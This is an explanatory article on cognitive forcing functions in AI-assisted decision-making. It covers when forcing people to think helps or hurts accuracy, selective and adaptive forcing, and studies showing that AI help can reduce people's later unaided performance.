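Forcing also fails if people stop using the tool. In Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva suggests that doctors and lawyers may tolerate extra steps in high-stakes work, but that people using consumer products typically abandon systems that make them think. He offers no data on how many leave, but even a small share could cancel the benefit of forcing. Suppose people are right 60% of the time alone, 80% with ordinary AI advice and 82% with a forcing step. If more than 9% of them give up the tool because of the step and work alone, average accuracy falls below 80%.

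The costs and benefits may also differ between people. The 2021 experiment gave only weak evidence that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy thinking (those with a high need for cognition), and Swaroop and colleagues found no statistically significant link between need for cognition and over-reliance. The difference is clearer when people have to request advice. In Buçinca and colleagues' exercise task, people with a low need for cognition requested it 21% of the time, compared with 52% for those with a high need. If seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points in both groups, the first would gain about 4 points on average and the second about 10, so a design meant to protect people who avoid effort could help them least.

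### Forcing only some decisions

Designers could avoid many of these drawbacks by forcing people to think only when doing so is likely to improve their decisions. In an invented example, an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. It marks 200 cases as uncertain, and these include 80 of its 100 errors. A forcing step raises people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the AI is right. Using the step in every case would result in 25 fewer correct decisions, while using it only in the marked cases would result in 10 more.

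| Cases with a forcing step | Extra errors corrected | Right answers lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 20 | 45 | 25 fewer correct |
| The 200 marked as uncertain | 16 | 6 | 10 more correct |
| 200 picked at random | 4 | 9 | 5 fewer correct |

Selective forcing works here because the AI is right in only 60% of the marked cases, so the required ratio is 1.5 instead of 9. Picking fewer cases doesn't help by itself.

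Buçinca and colleagues tested a related idea in their 2024 exercise experiments. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from data which actions bring the best results. From 142 people's recorded decisions, the software learned when to show a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, a button for requesting both, or nothing. It chose based on the kind of question, the person's need for cognition and what the person seemed to know.

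In tests with 316 and 964 people, those who received help chosen for accuracy did better than those who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. Some of them also outperformed the AI. In the larger test, those with a low need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI.

However, the software also had information on whether the AI's recommendation was right, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. When the recommendation was wrong, the software often withheld it, or hid it behind the button from people who seldom clicked. People therefore improved mainly because they saw fewer of the AI's errors, not because they thought harder. Each question had only two answers, so software with this information could have replaced a wrong recommendation with the right one. The experiments show how much selection could help with perfect information about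 the AI's errors.

A real system has to use the AI's confidence to decide when to add a forcing step, which is useful only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues note that confidence is still hard to estimate reliably for language models. If the AI were confident but wrong, no forcing step would appear, and people might take that as a sign that the answer was safe.

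Software could instead choose a design to suit each person. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into a half that over-relied more and a half that over-relied less. People's behavior in the first ten minutes predicted which half they would be in during the last ten, whereas personality questionnaires predicted it poorly. Among participants who saw a random mix of designs under time pressure, answering before seeing the advice raised the hard-puzzle scores of those who over-relied more from 55% to 70%. The others did about as well with either design and were faster when they saw the advice at once.

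That result is promising, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of probably about two dozen people who over-relied more, and Swaroop and colleagues did not test a system that adapted to each person. Such a system would need data on how each person responds to advice known to be wrong. Experimenters can arrange that easily, but hospital staff may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right, so the system would probably have to include past cases with known outcomes among the new ones.

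A system must also determine whether the person can correct the error. If the person can't, it would be better to refer the decision to someone else.

Showing advice on only selected cases can change how people respond to it. Without a countdown, participants who saw recommendations on only some puzzles over-relied on recommendations shown immediately more than participants who saw one on every puzzle, which researchers call a scarcity effect. The effect disappeared under time pressure, when over-reliance was already high. Designers therefore can't assume that a forcing step will have the same *g* and *l* when people encounter it only occasionally.

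### Learning and later performance without AI

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance in a single case from long-term dependence, in which people use AI for things they could do themselves and may lose the skill. Either can occur without the other, so people can become worse at a task without ever accepting wrong advice.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments, with 1,222 people, on how AI help affects later work. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems, some with an assistant built on GPT-5. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone. The third used reading comprehension.

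| Share of later problems solved alone | After AI help | Without earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first result probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a test before the practice, and the difference shrank to 6 points. People who had used AI also skipped more problems in the first experiment (20% against 11%), but the difference in skipping was smaller in the second and could be due to chance.

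The researchers had given the assistant the correct solutions to the fraction problems, so accepting its answers was appropriate reliance by the usual definition. People still did worse afterward. They may have missed out on practice or become less willing to work through a problem. A forcing function that only helped people reject wrong advice would have made no difference, because the assistant gave no wrong advice.

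How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of users who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. The groups had similar scores before the practice, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated.

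None of this shows that cognitive forcing prevents the decline, because the fraction experiments had no forcing condition. The closest evidence that Liu and colleagues cite is a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which high school students who practiced mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse alone. A tutoring version designed to support students' own work reduced the harm but didn't remove it. That suggests the form of help matters, but such a tutor changes both what students receive and how much they have to think.

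Some forcing functions are unlikely to help people learn. In Gajos and Mamykina's 2022 nutrition experiment, answering before seeing the AI's advice improved people's decisions but not their learning. People did learn when they saw an explanation without a recommendation and had to draw the conclusion themselves.

Buçinca and colleagues found in their exercise experiments that that design could increase over-reliance as well as learning. Help the software chose to promote learning produced better results than help chosen for accuracy, but only in the smaller experiment and only for people with a low need for cognition. Over-reliance and learning were essentially uncorrelated across participants in that experiment (0.008), so a design can improve one without improving the other.

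Researchers need to measure later unaided accuracy separately, and against a suitable comparison. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose tracking

(later unaided performance − earlier unaided performance) ÷ time between them

and treating a result of zero or more as a sign that people have kept their ability. They tested the measure only in a simulation. For learners, zero is too low a standard. A student who stays at 60% after a month with AI hasn't declined, but if similar students without it rose to 70%, the AI cost that student 10 points. Only a comparison group can reveal such a loss.

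If a forcing step helps people learn, it may be worth using even when it doesn't meet the break-even condition. Suppose it causes a trainee to make two extra mistakes per 100 cases over 500 cases, or 10 in total, but permanently raises the trainee's unaided accuracy by one percentage point. The trainee makes up for those mistakes after 1,000 later decisions without AI. A hospital could keep the 10 mistakes from affecting patients by having trainees practice on past cases.
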